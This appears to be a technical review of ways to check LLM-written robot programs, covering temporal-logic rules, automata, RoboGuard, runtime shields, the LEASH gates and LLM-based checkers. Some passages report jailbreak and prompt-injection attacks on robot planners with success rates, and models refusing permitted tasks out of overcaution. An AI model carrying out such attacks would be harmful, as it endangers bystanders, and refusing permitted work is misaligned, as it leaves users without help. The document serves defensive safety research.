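
If "store" stands for `place_in("mug", "drawer")` and "wash" for `wash("mug")`, the rule against storing a dirty mug is:

¬store U wash

This formula requires the robot to wash the mug at some point and not to store it before then. A program that leaves the mug unwashed on the table therefore breaks the rule. If the owner only wants to keep dirty mugs out of the drawer, the right operator is "weak until", written W, which drops the requirement to wash the mug.

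The version with W is a safety formula. Rodríguez and Sánchez define this in *SafeTap* as a formula for which every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by anything that happens later. For example, once the robot has put the dirty mug in the drawer, washing it doesn't undo the violation. "Eventually wash" is not a safety formula, because a robot that never stops running could always wash the mug later. If a program ends, a checker can decide both kinds of rule when it reaches the last line.

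To apply the formula, a tool converts it into an automaton, a table of states that says how each call changes the current state. The mug rule needs three states:

| Current state | After `wash` | After `store` | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwashed (start) | Washed | Violated | Unwashed |
| Washed | Washed | Washed | Washed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

In the program above, `open` and `grasp` leave the automaton in "Unwashed". The third call stores the mug, which moves the automaton to "Violated". No call leads out of that state, so the checker rejects the program at that call. If the program washes the mug straight after grasping it, the automaton moves to "Washed" and stays there. A program that ends in "Unwashed" breaks the rule written with U but not the one written with W.

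The automaton runs alongside the symbolic state and needs one lookup per call. A checker that explores several paths through a program can still merge two of them, but only if their automata are also in the same state.

The rule is separate from the preconditions of `place_in` because a precondition should include only what a skill needs in order to work, and a robot can put a dirty mug in a drawer. Making `Clean(x)` a precondition would give the same result here, but the robot would then have to wash a box of screws before putting it in a drawer. Keeping the rule separate also lets the owner change it without editing the action model.

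### Checking a whole program against the rules

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, applied such rules to robot programs with branches and loops. Their tool turns a program's syntax tree into an automaton, much like a control-flow graph, and combines it with a model of all possible sensor readings. A model checker then searches every reachable state of the combination for violations of each rule.

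One rule for an outdoor robot says that if it sees a pedestrian, it must not drive at the next step:

□(pedestrian → X ¬drive)

GPT-4o-mini wrote a program for turning right at a junction in which the robot stops for a pedestrian and then drives on without looking again. The model checker found that a second pedestrian could arrive after the robot had stopped. In another task, the robot had to fetch a backpack and could ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. The model checker found that if someone took the backpack and answered "no", the robot would ask the next person for a backpack that was no longer there. A few test runs could easily miss both cases.

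The model checker finds them because its model lets any sensor reading follow any other. That is reasonable for pedestrians, who come and go, but too pessimistic for drawers. Calling `open("drawer")` doesn't make the drawer open in this model, and an open drawer may be closed again one line later. A rule that the drawer must be open before the robot stores anything could therefore block a correct program. An action model would supply the missing effects of calls like `open("drawer")`.

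Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem meant to save work on long tasks. If several programs each obey a safety rule, and the step from one program to the next doesn't break it, then running them in sequence should obey it too. This works for the rules in the paper, which all concern one step or two neighbouring steps, but not for every safety rule. For example, a rule might require that after pouring coffee into the mug, the robot must wash the mug before storing it. One program pours coffee and puts the mug on the table. The next opens the drawer, picks up the mug and stores it. Each program obeys the rule when it runs alone, and the step between them doesn't break it, but running them in sequence does, because the robot stores the mug without washing it.

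Finally, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on 100 programs that had passed the checks, which took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. On new driving tasks, the probability of obeying the rules rose by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. The model did equally well without fine-tuning when its prompt contained one good example, so fine-tuning mainly helps when no such example is available. The 30 percent gain reported in the abstract is an average over tasks for two other robots, with 20 programs per task. In 2026, Shi and colleagues also used a checker's verdicts to train a household planner.

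### From ordinary language to formulas

Yang and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand, and a small slip can change what such a formula means. One of their driving rules reads, as printed:

□(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop)

The sign ∨ means "or". The condition is true when there is a stop sign and no pedestrian or car, so the rule forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign on an empty road. The rule was probably meant to forbid stopping without a reason, which the formula would do without the negation in front of "stop sign". The negation may be only a printing error, but if the experiments also used it, the verdicts rewarded programs for ignoring stop signs.

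Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, let a language model do the translation. The designer of their system, RoboGuard, gives it rules in ordinary language. The experiments used three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the rules, a list of the robot's functions and the robot's current map of places and objects. It doesn't see the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it.
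2. It reasons through each rule and writes formulas about particular actions, for example that the robot must never call `goto(region_2)`.
3. An ordinary program joins the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton.
4. The automaton steps through the plan that a second language model has written for the user. If it ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that follows the safety formulas.

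Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with GPT-4o in both roles. The harmful requests included blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. The table shows the percentage of attempts that led to an unsafe plan in simulation, with 210 attempts for each kind of request:

| Form of the request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Inside a manipulative template | 82.3 | 0.9 |
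| Reworded by an automated attack on the planner | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| Reworded by an attack that can also see RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2 |

On a real wheeled robot, the automated attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. The ten harmless tasks worked both with and without RoboGuard, but ten are too few to estimate how often it blocks reasonable requests. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, counts enforcing temporal formulas among the most rigorous defences.

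The automaton enforces whatever formulas it receives, so Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the translation into formulas. The model sometimes missed a rule that depended on the order of events, or did not identify a hammer as a possible weapon. When it wrote the formulas without reasoning first, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in the office building used for this test. More random sampling raised the share further, to 25.7%, but made no difference when the model reasoned first.

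The formulas also depend on the map. In one real test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. At first there was nobody on the map, so RoboGuard did not write a rule and let the robot explore. It added the rule once the robot detected someone. If the cameras fail to detect a person, RoboGuard will not add the rule.

A translation can be flawed even if it seems to include every word of the original rule. The formula ¬store U wash is a fair reading of "wash the mug before storing it", but its automaton never leaves the "Washed" state once it gets there. The checker would therefore pass a program that has the robot wash the mug, pour coffee into it and store it. As with action rules, a test that should fail, such as the sequence wash, pour, store, would expose the mistake.

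### A shield computed in advance

RoboGuard judges a plan before the robot carries it out. The system that Rodríguez and Sánchez presented at KR 2026, a conference on knowledge representation, judges each action as the robot is about to take it. It controls a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates commands such as "gallop forward quickly" into 17 bits that encode the gait, the speed, which feet touch the ground, and so on. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. Engineers write the rules directly as formulas, for example:

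□(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

Before the robot starts, a tool uses these rules to compute a "shield". It treats the problem as a game. The surroundings can produce any allowed sensor reading, and the robot must respond with an action that breaks no rule now and leaves it able to obey them all later. If the robot can always do this, the tool stores the robot's responses in an automaton. If some sequence of readings would leave the robot without a permitted action, no shield exists for those rules.

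While the robot is operating, the shield looks up each proposed action. It allows permitted actions and replaces forbidden ones. For example, it can replace a gallop on slippery ground with a slower trot. Its internal state records relevant past events, so it can also enforce rules such as slowing down after a period of high speed.

| | RoboGuard | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the formulas | a language model writes them for each scene | engineers write them once |
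| What it judges | a whole plan | one action at a time |
| After a violation | it replaces the plan | it replaces the action |
| A hazard nobody anticipated | a general rule may cover it | it has no effect unless a formula covers it |

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps for each of four robot designs. Without the shield, they recorded 495 violations when people gave the commands and 560 when a language model did. With the shield, they recorded none. The method guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The simulator also reports the terrain in the same categories that the shield uses. On a real robot, a sensor might classify ice as flat ground, and the shield would then allow a gallop.

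Each lookup took about 0.1 milliseconds, a small part of the 20 milliseconds available per step. The paper reports 3.6 milliseconds for each translation by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems far too fast for a call to a large model, so the timing of the complete system is less certain. Enforcing safety also slowed the robot. Under odd commands such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", its average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08 on a scale from 0 to 15.

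Replacing single actions works better for walking than for code policies. A robot that trots instead of galloping can usually carry on with the next command, but later lines in a program rely on earlier ones. If a shield blocked the dirty mug from being stored and did nothing instead, the next line of the program at the start of this section, `take_out`, would fail because the hand would still be full. For a code policy, it would make more sense to stop and ask the model to rewrite the rest, as VeBot does after a failed check.

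### When the instruction itself is harmful

Suppose a user asks the robot to put a phone in a bowl, and the bowl is full of water. The program picks up the phone and places it in the bowl. The preconditions hold, the program reaches its goal, and a rule about mugs would not apply. The verifier can block the program only if someone has written a rule against putting electronic devices in liquid, and the symbolic state records that the phone is an electronic device and that the bowl contains water. Stopping the robot from putting a lit candle in a box of paper would require another rule and more predicates.

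*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark of such situations with 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real robot arm. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, like the one about the phone. Others are acceptable but call for care, such as moving a cup past a laptop. In the remaining tasks, a hand or a pet suddenly gets in the way, a note in the scene contains a false order, or the robot has to remember an earlier warning about an allergy. The models propose actions or skills step by step instead of writing a complete program first.

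The LEASH safeguard has three "gates". The first checks the user's instruction, the second checks each action the model proposes, and the third checks the situation just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something. All three use the same 13 rules, written in ordinary language, such as "Keep electrical devices out of liquids".

At each of these gates, a fast AI model receives the rules, the camera images and the proposed action, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The action goes ahead if the score is above 0.5, or above 0.3 at the third gate. This check is not symbolic, so there is no formula to inspect and no proof that the robot obeys the rules. However, nobody has to define a predicate for water in a bowl, because the model can detect it in the image.

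The table shows the share of harmful runs in simulation and the number of harmful runs out of 13 on the real robot:

| Model | Simulation, without LEASH (%) | Simulation, with LEASH (%) | Real robot, without LEASH | Real robot, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2 | 0.0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1 | 5.8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2 | 12.7 | not tested | not tested |
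| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 | 5 |

People judged all the outcomes using a broad definition of harm. It included carrying milk over a power strip without spilling any, and reaching for the phone even if the robot then stopped. Each task was run only once on the real robot, so those results are a rough guide.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the gates, because Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules without them. LEASH also gives the 13 rules to the model that controls the robot, which otherwise receives none. In simulation, the first gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest of the harmful tasks themselves. Much of the gain for these two models may therefore come from a better prompt.

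At least 98% of the actions that the other two gates approved were safe. This is weak evidence that the gates work, because a good model proposes few harmful actions anyway. The blocked actions never ran, so there is no record of how many were harmless.

Some models were too cautious. On the real robot, the four best models completed 11 of the 13 tasks with LEASH. The two they never completed, with or without LEASH, were moving a cleaver around a hand and putting a knife down next to a hand. In the simulated medication tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused to put even the first pill into a drink, although it was permitted.

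RoboRisk offers some evidence about symbolic rules, because each simulated task comes with a program that tests predicates such as whether a device has entered a liquid. Zhu and colleagues used the programs' results only as a reference and had a person review every run, since they couldn't define every possible hazard in advance. When a rule does cover a hazard, though, a symbolic check applies it the same way every time.

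Some hazards don't show up in a program's skill calls. `place_in("cup", "basket")` is the same call whether the arm carries the cup of milk over the power strip or around it. Without LEASH, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 32% of the simulated tasks that called for a safer way of doing something, far more than in any other category. A checker would need the arm's planned path and the objects' positions to catch a dangerous route.

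Harmful instructions can also come from someone other than the user. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) introduces a benchmark for coding agents that control robots, which includes orders that an outsider has hidden in an email the agent reads during its task. A symbolic checker applies the same rules to every program, regardless of where the order came from or whether someone has deliberately tampered with the planning model. However, *PROTEA* (2026), which proposes a defence for robot planning in adversarial scenarios, treats this wider problem as needing its own protection.

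In other cases, the harm lies only in the reason for the request. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) takes ordinary tasks, such as turning on a stove, and adds stories that make them harmful without changing their wording. The robots in that experiment don't write code, but the problem would be the same for one that did. A program that turns on a stove to cook dinner can be identical to one that turns it on to start a fire, so a checker that examines only the program and the room must accept both or reject both.

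## Can a language model do the checking?

A symbolic checker needs a written rule to stop a robot from putting a phone in a bowl of water. A language model may flag this action without one, because its training text covers water damage to phones. It also needs no hand-written action model, and it can read any Python program, including loops and arithmetic that a restricted language would forbid.

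*VerifyLLM* gives the example of a plan to pour water into an upside-down glass. Few engineers would think to write a predicate that rules this out. *PerceptTwin* (2026) describes a system that runs a robot's plan in a simulated copy of the scene and shows a language model the state before and after. The model judges whether the plan worked and whether people would want the result, which no list of preconditions covers.

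The case against is that nothing ties a model's verdict to the rules, even when the rules are correct and in its prompt.

### The same rules under different names

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports on GPT-4 both writing and checking plans for stacking blocks. After the repair loop, 55 of 100 plans were valid, compared with 88 when a symbolic validator did the checking. GPT-4 had accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Samani and Atkeson calculate that 100 such checks stop seven bad plans and one good one.

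Those counts make GPT-4 look worse than it probably was. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the invalid plans in the sample were there because it had already accepted them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a much lower false acceptance rate for similar problems (19% instead of 84%), but a higher false rejection rate (15% instead of 2%). It then shows what happened when the actions and properties had misleading names:

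| | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Misleading names | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |

The rules were the same apart from the names, yet the language model checker went from fairly lenient to rejecting nearly everything. A symbolic checker only tests whether names match, so changing every `grasp` in the rules and the program to `attack` would not change its verdict.

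A better prompt helps a great deal. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) gave the model each action's preconditions and effects and told it to go through the plan one action at a time. With this self-critique, the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's block-stacking plans that were valid rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. On a larger set of such problems, a majority vote among five critiques worked almost as well as a symbolic validator. But a prompt that lists every precondition and effect contains an action model, which somebody still has to write.

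*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found no such gain. It checked every action of its agents against hidden PDDL rules, and adding a critic did not improve on a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The systems also recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of episodes, so a repair loop that relied on them would usually keep trying to solve it. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and already old.

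### Statler: a model that writes the state down

Following a program requires remembering what each step changed, and early language models were bad at this. *Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem with a shell game in which GPT-3 had to say which of three cups hid a ball after a series of swaps. GPT-3 did best when prompted to write down the ball's position after each swap, and the advantage of this prompt over the others grew with the number of swaps.

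Statler uses two prompted language models to write robot code and track the state of the world. The "world-state reader" receives an instruction and the current state, and writes the code. The "world-state writer" then updates the state, which is a structured list of objects and their properties. For example, if the instruction is to put a dirty cyan block on a clean yellow one, the writer records the cyan block's new position and marks the yellow block as dirty. A symbolic checker would make these updates using add and delete lists, but the writer relies on only a few worked examples.

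To complete a test episode, the system had to handle all of its 5 to 16 instructions correctly. Statler completed 50% of episodes about moving blocks, 40% of those about dirty blocks and 55% of those about weights. Code as Policies, which keeps no state, completed none. The difference came from instructions that depended on earlier steps. In the dirty-block episodes, Statler handled 15 of 23 such instructions and Code as Policies handled 1 of 20.

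The writer also recorded blocks as clean or dirty when nobody had mentioned their condition, and it sometimes marked a block as dirty after a clean block was placed on it. These wrong effects can appear in one update and not the next, so nobody can fix them permanently, as they could a faulty rule.

Statler helps a model write the next piece of code but doesn't block any programs. In later tests, it came second to NeSyCR, which uses a symbolic tool for state updates.

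### Simulating a drone in words

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, turned the idea into a check before the robot moves. (They are not the team behind Predictive Code World.) Their system uses a language model in three roles:

1. The code generator writes a Python program for the task.
2. The simulator reads the program without running it and describes in words how the robot would move.
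3. The evaluator compares this description with the task and reports any mismatch to the code generator, which tries again.

In one example, a drone has to fly around a square with 5-metre sides, going forward first. The first program adds 5 to the wrong coordinate. The simulator's description has the drone flying east, the evaluator's feedback is that "forward" meant north, and the second program is correct.

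The main test had 20 drone tasks with 6 to 19 actions each. Wang, Li and colleagues ran every task three times with two small OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on two simulated flight controllers. They compared their method with a model that judges the code directly and with two methods that run the code in a physics simulator. One of those two passes the drone's positions to the evaluator as numbers, and the other converts them into sentences. These are the success rates in per cent:

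| Source of the feedback | AirSim, o3-mini | AirSim, o4-mini | Gazebo, o3-mini | Gazebo, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the code directly | 43.3 | 33.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| Model simulates the code in words | 85.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Physics simulator, numbers | 73.3 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| Physics simulator, sentences | 85.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 93.3 |

The text-based simulation did as well as the best method that ran the code. Each figure comes from 60 runs, and the differences between the two methods amount to a single run. The text-based simulation also doesn't require building a simulator for each robot or waiting while a simulated drone watches an area for 15 minutes.

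Judging the code directly did far worse. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which was taken from another system, but making the model spell out the movements seems to matter a lot. Success rates with the text-based simulator were still 72% and 68% when its prompt left out the rules and worked examples.

In tests on real robots, with eight tasks per robot, the method succeeded in 87.5% of drone runs with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini. On a small ground vehicle, it succeeded in 87.5% of runs with either model. The comparison methods were not tested on real robots.

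Wang, Li and colleagues also measured the checker separately from the success rate, which few robot studies do. The simulator described 97.5% of correct programs accurately with o3-mini and 100% with o4-mini. They then gave the evaluator one correct and one faulty program for each task. The percentages they report fit these counts for the two models together:

| Source of the description | Correct programs misjudged | Faulty programs misjudged |
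|---|---|---|
| Language model | 9 of 120 | 11 of 120 |
| Physics simulator | 10 of 120 | 9 of 120 |

A faulty program counts as misjudged if the evaluator missed the fault or explained it wrongly, so the false acceptance rate was at most 9%. The evaluator was wrong about 8% of the time even when a physics simulator supplied the description. Most of the errors therefore arose when a model compared the description with the task, so a more accurate simulation would hardly reduce them.

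The prompt for the simulator lists six functions and five rules about directions and angles, which make up a small action model in prose. It also seems to contain a mistake, because its rules define a positive step along the Y axis as a flight east, while a worked example describes such a step as a flight west. If the models received the prompt as printed, they mostly followed the rule and ignored the example. That was useful here, but a model can also overlook correct parts of a prompt.

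The drones flew in open air, and the faults were mostly about where they went. A household robot has to keep track of more kinds of change. *From Word to World* (2025) measured how well models predict the next state in SciWorld, a text game about science experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, or 73% with three examples in the prompt. Open models trained on the game's records reached 98%. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such predictions, arithmetic and changes that the environment makes by itself are particularly difficult to predict.

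### VerifyLLM: what the temporal logic adds

*VerifyLLM* combines a language model with the temporal logic of the previous section. The model first translates the task into a formula, and an ordinary program checks the formula's syntax. With a second prompt, the model then goes through the plan one action at a time. The prompt contains a few neighbouring actions and the names that occur in the formula, and the model chooses whether to keep the action, move it, remove it or insert a missing one before it.

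Nothing tests the plan against the formula. In the paper's tea-making example, the formula is:

◇heat_water ∧ ◇add_tea ∧ ◇serve

The formula requires each action to happen at some point, in any order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. The formula works mainly as a list of keywords for the second prompt.

This probably explains why the translation contributed so little. The table compares the corrected plans with reference plans, using average counts per plan:

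| Version | Actions out of order | Missing actions | Extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans from a small Llama model | 16.48 | 10.28 | 9.14 |
| Corrected by Claude, without the formula | 9.80 | 10.25 | 8.25 |
| Corrected by Claude, with the formula | 9.47 | 10.17 | 8.32 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the language model. It mostly fixed the order of actions and restored almost none of the missing ones, although finding a missing step is one of the things a precondition check does best. When the small Llama model corrected the plans itself, they ended up with more missing actions than before (11.18).

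The scores are also rough, because they penalise any plan that differs from the reference, even one that would work. One extra action near the start shifts all later actions out of position. No robot or simulator ran the plans, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the corrected plans would succeed.

### Comparing the code with the instruction

In some cases, the correct answer exists only in the wording of the instruction. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) studied a vehicle that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. GPT-4o reads a description of the site and writes a few lines of code that specify the boundaries, the start, the targets and the edges of each obstacle. A symbolic control tool then computes a route that is safe if those numbers are right.

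If the description puts an obstacle's edge at 6.0 and the code has 6.5, the tool cannot detect the difference. A second GPT-4o prompt, the Checker Agent, therefore compares the code with the description. It either approves the code or lists the mismatches for another attempt.

The test used 20 sites with three differently worded descriptions each, 60 in all:

| Method | Correct results out of 60 |
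|---|---|
| GPT-4o plans the route itself | 7 |
| GPT-4o writes the code | 34 |
| GPT-4o writes the code and the Checker Agent reviews it | 39 |

Without the checker, all 26 faulty programs ran. With it, 21 descriptions still led to faulty code, but the Checker Agent blocked most of those programs, missing what Bayat and colleagues call "a few cases". Blocking therefore helped more than repair, which reduced the number of faulty programs by a net five. The study's categories don't include correct code that the checker rejected, so its false rejection rate can't be calculated from the results.

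In the published version, Bayat and colleagues report that every error was a misreading of the description, not a syntax error. They also report that success rose from 20% to 80%, counting a site as solved if any of its three descriptions worked. When each description is counted separately, success rose from 12% to 65%. With the checker, 10 sites succeeded with all three wordings and another 6 with only one or two, so the outcome still depended on wording or chance.

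The loop stops after two rounds because, in longer loops, the coding model sometimes began to produce wrong code that looked valid enough for the checker to approve. Symbolic rules can also have gaps that let wrong code pass, as happened with the empty mug program, but an engineer can find such a gap and fix it permanently.

### Model and symbolic checkers side by side

Writing symbolic rules can take less work than it sounds. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for household plans with about 250 lines of handwritten Python. It checks each plan in 0.008 milliseconds without calling a language model. Adding it to a planner that previously had no check increased the share of steps completed in simulation by up to 11 percentage points.

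| | Symbolic checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up effort | rules for every skill, plus a starting state | a prompt with the functions, conventions and examples |
| Coverage | faults that its predicates and rules can express | potentially any fault, including a misread instruction |
| Repeatability | same verdict every time for the same input | can vary between runs and with wording |
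| False acceptances | none by its own rules, otherwise depends on what they omit | at most 9% of faulty drone programs, 19% of invalid block plans |
| False rejections | none by its own rules, otherwise depends on superfluous conditions | 8% of correct drone programs, 15% of valid block plans |

The last two rows are not a fair comparison, because the block-stacking tests used the symbolic validator's answers as the correct ones, which made it perfect by definition. On a real robot, both kinds of checker should be judged by whether the program does the task safely. By that standard, every missing rule also counts against the symbolic checker.

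No study seems to have given the same robot programs to both kinds of checker and counted each one's wrong verdicts. The closest is an experiment by Ahn and colleagues. It compared a model-based screen with NeSyRo, which combines a model's confidence with a planner's verdict, and the two did about equally well when no information was missing. But the experiment measured task completion, which also depends on the robot's movements. A proper test would plant swapped lines and missing steps in the programs, as well as faults that no rule mentions, like the phone in the water.

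Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to use a symbolic check for everything the rules cover and a model for the rest. The model could block a program but not overrule a symbolic rejection. The drawback is that false rejections from both checks add up.

### Do the results from 2025 still hold?

The older figures for following rules are almost certainly out of date. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 block-stacking problems in a set chosen to be hard for classical planners, and *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports valid plans of several hundred steps. A model that kept losing track of the state could hardly write such plans. GPT-4's leniency in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, and their error rate is probably lower than the 8% of o3-mini and o4-mini.

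Common sense about safety has improved less evenly, although it is the main reason to use a model. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports that 99.5% of GPT-5's plans were feasible, but only 81.4% of the feasible ones were safe. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safe share was 48.2%. GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboRisk showed that newer models also have gaps.

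Those figures are about planning, and judging may be easier. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), GPT-5 graded other models' answers about hazards to robots and people. It passed 4.5% of the answers that human experts had failed in one part of the test and 5.9% in the other. The answers were not programs, so the rates for robot code may differ.

Small tests will also become less informative as models improve. If a new model caught every fault in 60 independent faulty programs, its actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 5%.

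## Why do programs that pass the check still fail?

A program that passes the check can still fail if the proof's assumptions about the starting facts, the skills or outside interference are wrong. Even if those assumptions hold, the action model may leave out something the task depends on, or the goal may differ from what the user wanted.

### The starting facts are wrong

The checker gets its starting facts from cameras and perception software, which make mistakes. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured some of these mistakes in *RUIBench*, a benchmark of 30 tasks in which coding agents control robot arms. On 100 labelled images, the perception software found 93% of the objects, with position errors of 0.5 to 0.7 cm. If misses are independent, the software would find all the objects for a program that needs four only about 75% of the time. On the real robot, two cameras sometimes gave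 positions for the same object that differed by up to 1.5 cm. That difference hardly matters for `On(mug, table)`, but it can change whether the checker records a small block as in a box or on its rim.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives an example of a single wrong fact. A robot had to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. In one camera view, the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's fingers, but two other views showed them still on the table. A vision-language model received all three views, and its output was that the gripper was holding the grapes. If `Holding(grapes)` were on its list of facts, a checker would let the robot move its empty gripper to the box.

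A missing fact can prompt the robot to look again, as in NeSyRo, but the robot may have no reason to recheck a wrong one. Reading the facts from each camera separately and comparing them could have exposed this contradiction.

### The facts leave out size and reach

Even a list of true facts omits most of the geometry. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* describes a system that uses a language model to write programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots. The system first checks the text of each program for structural errors, such as an unclosed procedure, and checks that it includes the tools, signals and movements the user asked for. It then runs the program in RobotStudio, ABB's simulator.

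In one task, a suction tool moves boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The release height was right for boxes 100 mm tall, with the tool letting go 40 mm above the top of a box standing on the pallet. The program reused this height for boxes 200 mm tall:

100 mm + 40 mm = 140 mm above the pallet

200 mm − 140 mm = 60 mm below the top of the taller box

In the simulator, the tip of the tool ended up inside the box, and the box didn't come off. A real box would presumably have hit the pallet while the arm still had 60 mm to descend.

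The program's text was valid, and the arm could reach every target. A symbolic checker would probably have passed it too, because the tool was holding a box and the pallet had room for it. The simulation exposed the fault because the system switched off the suction and then checked whether the box stayed on the pallet or kept moving with the tool. Raising the release height by 100 mm fixed the fault.

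The second task was to build a pyramid of 14 blocks. With the shorter blocks, the program worked on the first attempt. With the taller blocks, which had to go on a different pallet, the first two versions failed because some positions were out of reach. The third version placed six blocks and then stopped with an error because one of the robot's wrist joints had gone out of range. A symbolic checker would apply the same preconditions to the seventh placement as to the first six, but the arm's posture had changed over the repeated movements. The final version turned the joint back to near zero before returning to the home position, and placed all 14 blocks.

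An engineer could add a predicate such as `Reachable(position)`, but a motion planner would have to compute its value for every position and arm posture.

These are case studies from a single simulated workplace, which experts had set up in advance with tools, signals and 3D models. A person also decided when to run a correction and confirmed the final results.

A program that passes in simulation can still fail on the real machine. Li and colleagues report on ReSkill, a system that rebuilds a real task in simulation, develops a program there and then runs it unchanged on the robot. Its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones across eight tasks. In robotic endoscopy, a controller that seemed to work in replays of recorded data completed none of its 16 physical insertion attempts.

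### LEAP: testing a motion for every value perception allows

A simulator usually tests a motion with one value for each quantity, such as the weight of a cup. If the real cup is heavier, the result may not hold. In *LEAP* (short for "Lean as Policy"), Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026) test a motion against all the values that the robot's measurements allow. Lean is a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

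The system works in five steps:

1. Perception software describes each quantity as an interval. For example, the mass of a glass cup is between 0.32 and 0.40 kg.
2. A language model writes constraints in Lean that describe every valid motion, using a library of physical laws. Some constraints express the goal, such as that the cup ends up lifted. Others express physics, such as that the grip doesn't slip, or the robot's own limits, such as the range of its joints.
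3. A solver, which uses no language model, searches for a motion that satisfies the constraints.
4. A verifier tests this motion against every constraint.
5. The robot carries out the motion once and then updates its measurements.

Every constraint has the form g(q, θ) ≥ 0, where q is a motion and θ is one possible scene, with a single value for each quantity. Let Θ be the set of all scenes that the intervals allow, and B(q) the set of motions that the robot might actually make when told to make q, since no arm follows commands perfectly. The motion q earns a certificate if, for every constraint g:

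g(q′, θ) ≥ 0 for every q′ in B(q) and every θ in Θ

There are infinitely many such combinations, so the verifier can't try them one by one. It uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to find a value that g can never fall below. If this lower bound is at least zero for every constraint, the verifier certifies the motion. The bound can be lower than the true minimum, so the verifier may fail to certify a sound motion. In that case, it can test a random sample of scenes and report how many satisfy every constraint.

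One of the constraints describes friction. When two fingers squeeze an object, each presses with a force N. If μ is the coefficient of friction, each finger can hold up to μN against gravity. The object has mass m and weight mg, so the grip holds if:

2μN ≥ mg

For the cup, Fan and colleagues use μ = 0.5 and a maximum force of 15 N, so the fingers can hold up to 2 × 0.5 × 15 = 15 N. If the interval of 0.32 to 0.40 kg is for the empty cup, its weight is between 3.1 and 3.9 N. Water doubles the estimated mass, which gives a weight between 6.3 and 7.8 N. Three choices of force give these results:

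| Force per finger | Friction limit | Empty cup (3.1 to 3.9 N) | Full cup (6.3 to 7.8 N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 N | 15 N | holds for every mass | holds for every mass |
| 7.5 N | 7.5 N | holds for every mass | holds only up to 0.76 kg |
| 5 N | 5 N | holds for every mass | slips for every mass |

The middle row shows why the intervals matter. A check that used only the midpoint of the full cup's mass interval, 0.72 kg, would calculate a weight of 7.1 N and pass the grip. The verifier also checks a mass of 0.80 kg, at which the cup would slip, so it does not issue the certificate. A symbolic checker represents all six cases as `Holding(cup)` and cannot distinguish them.

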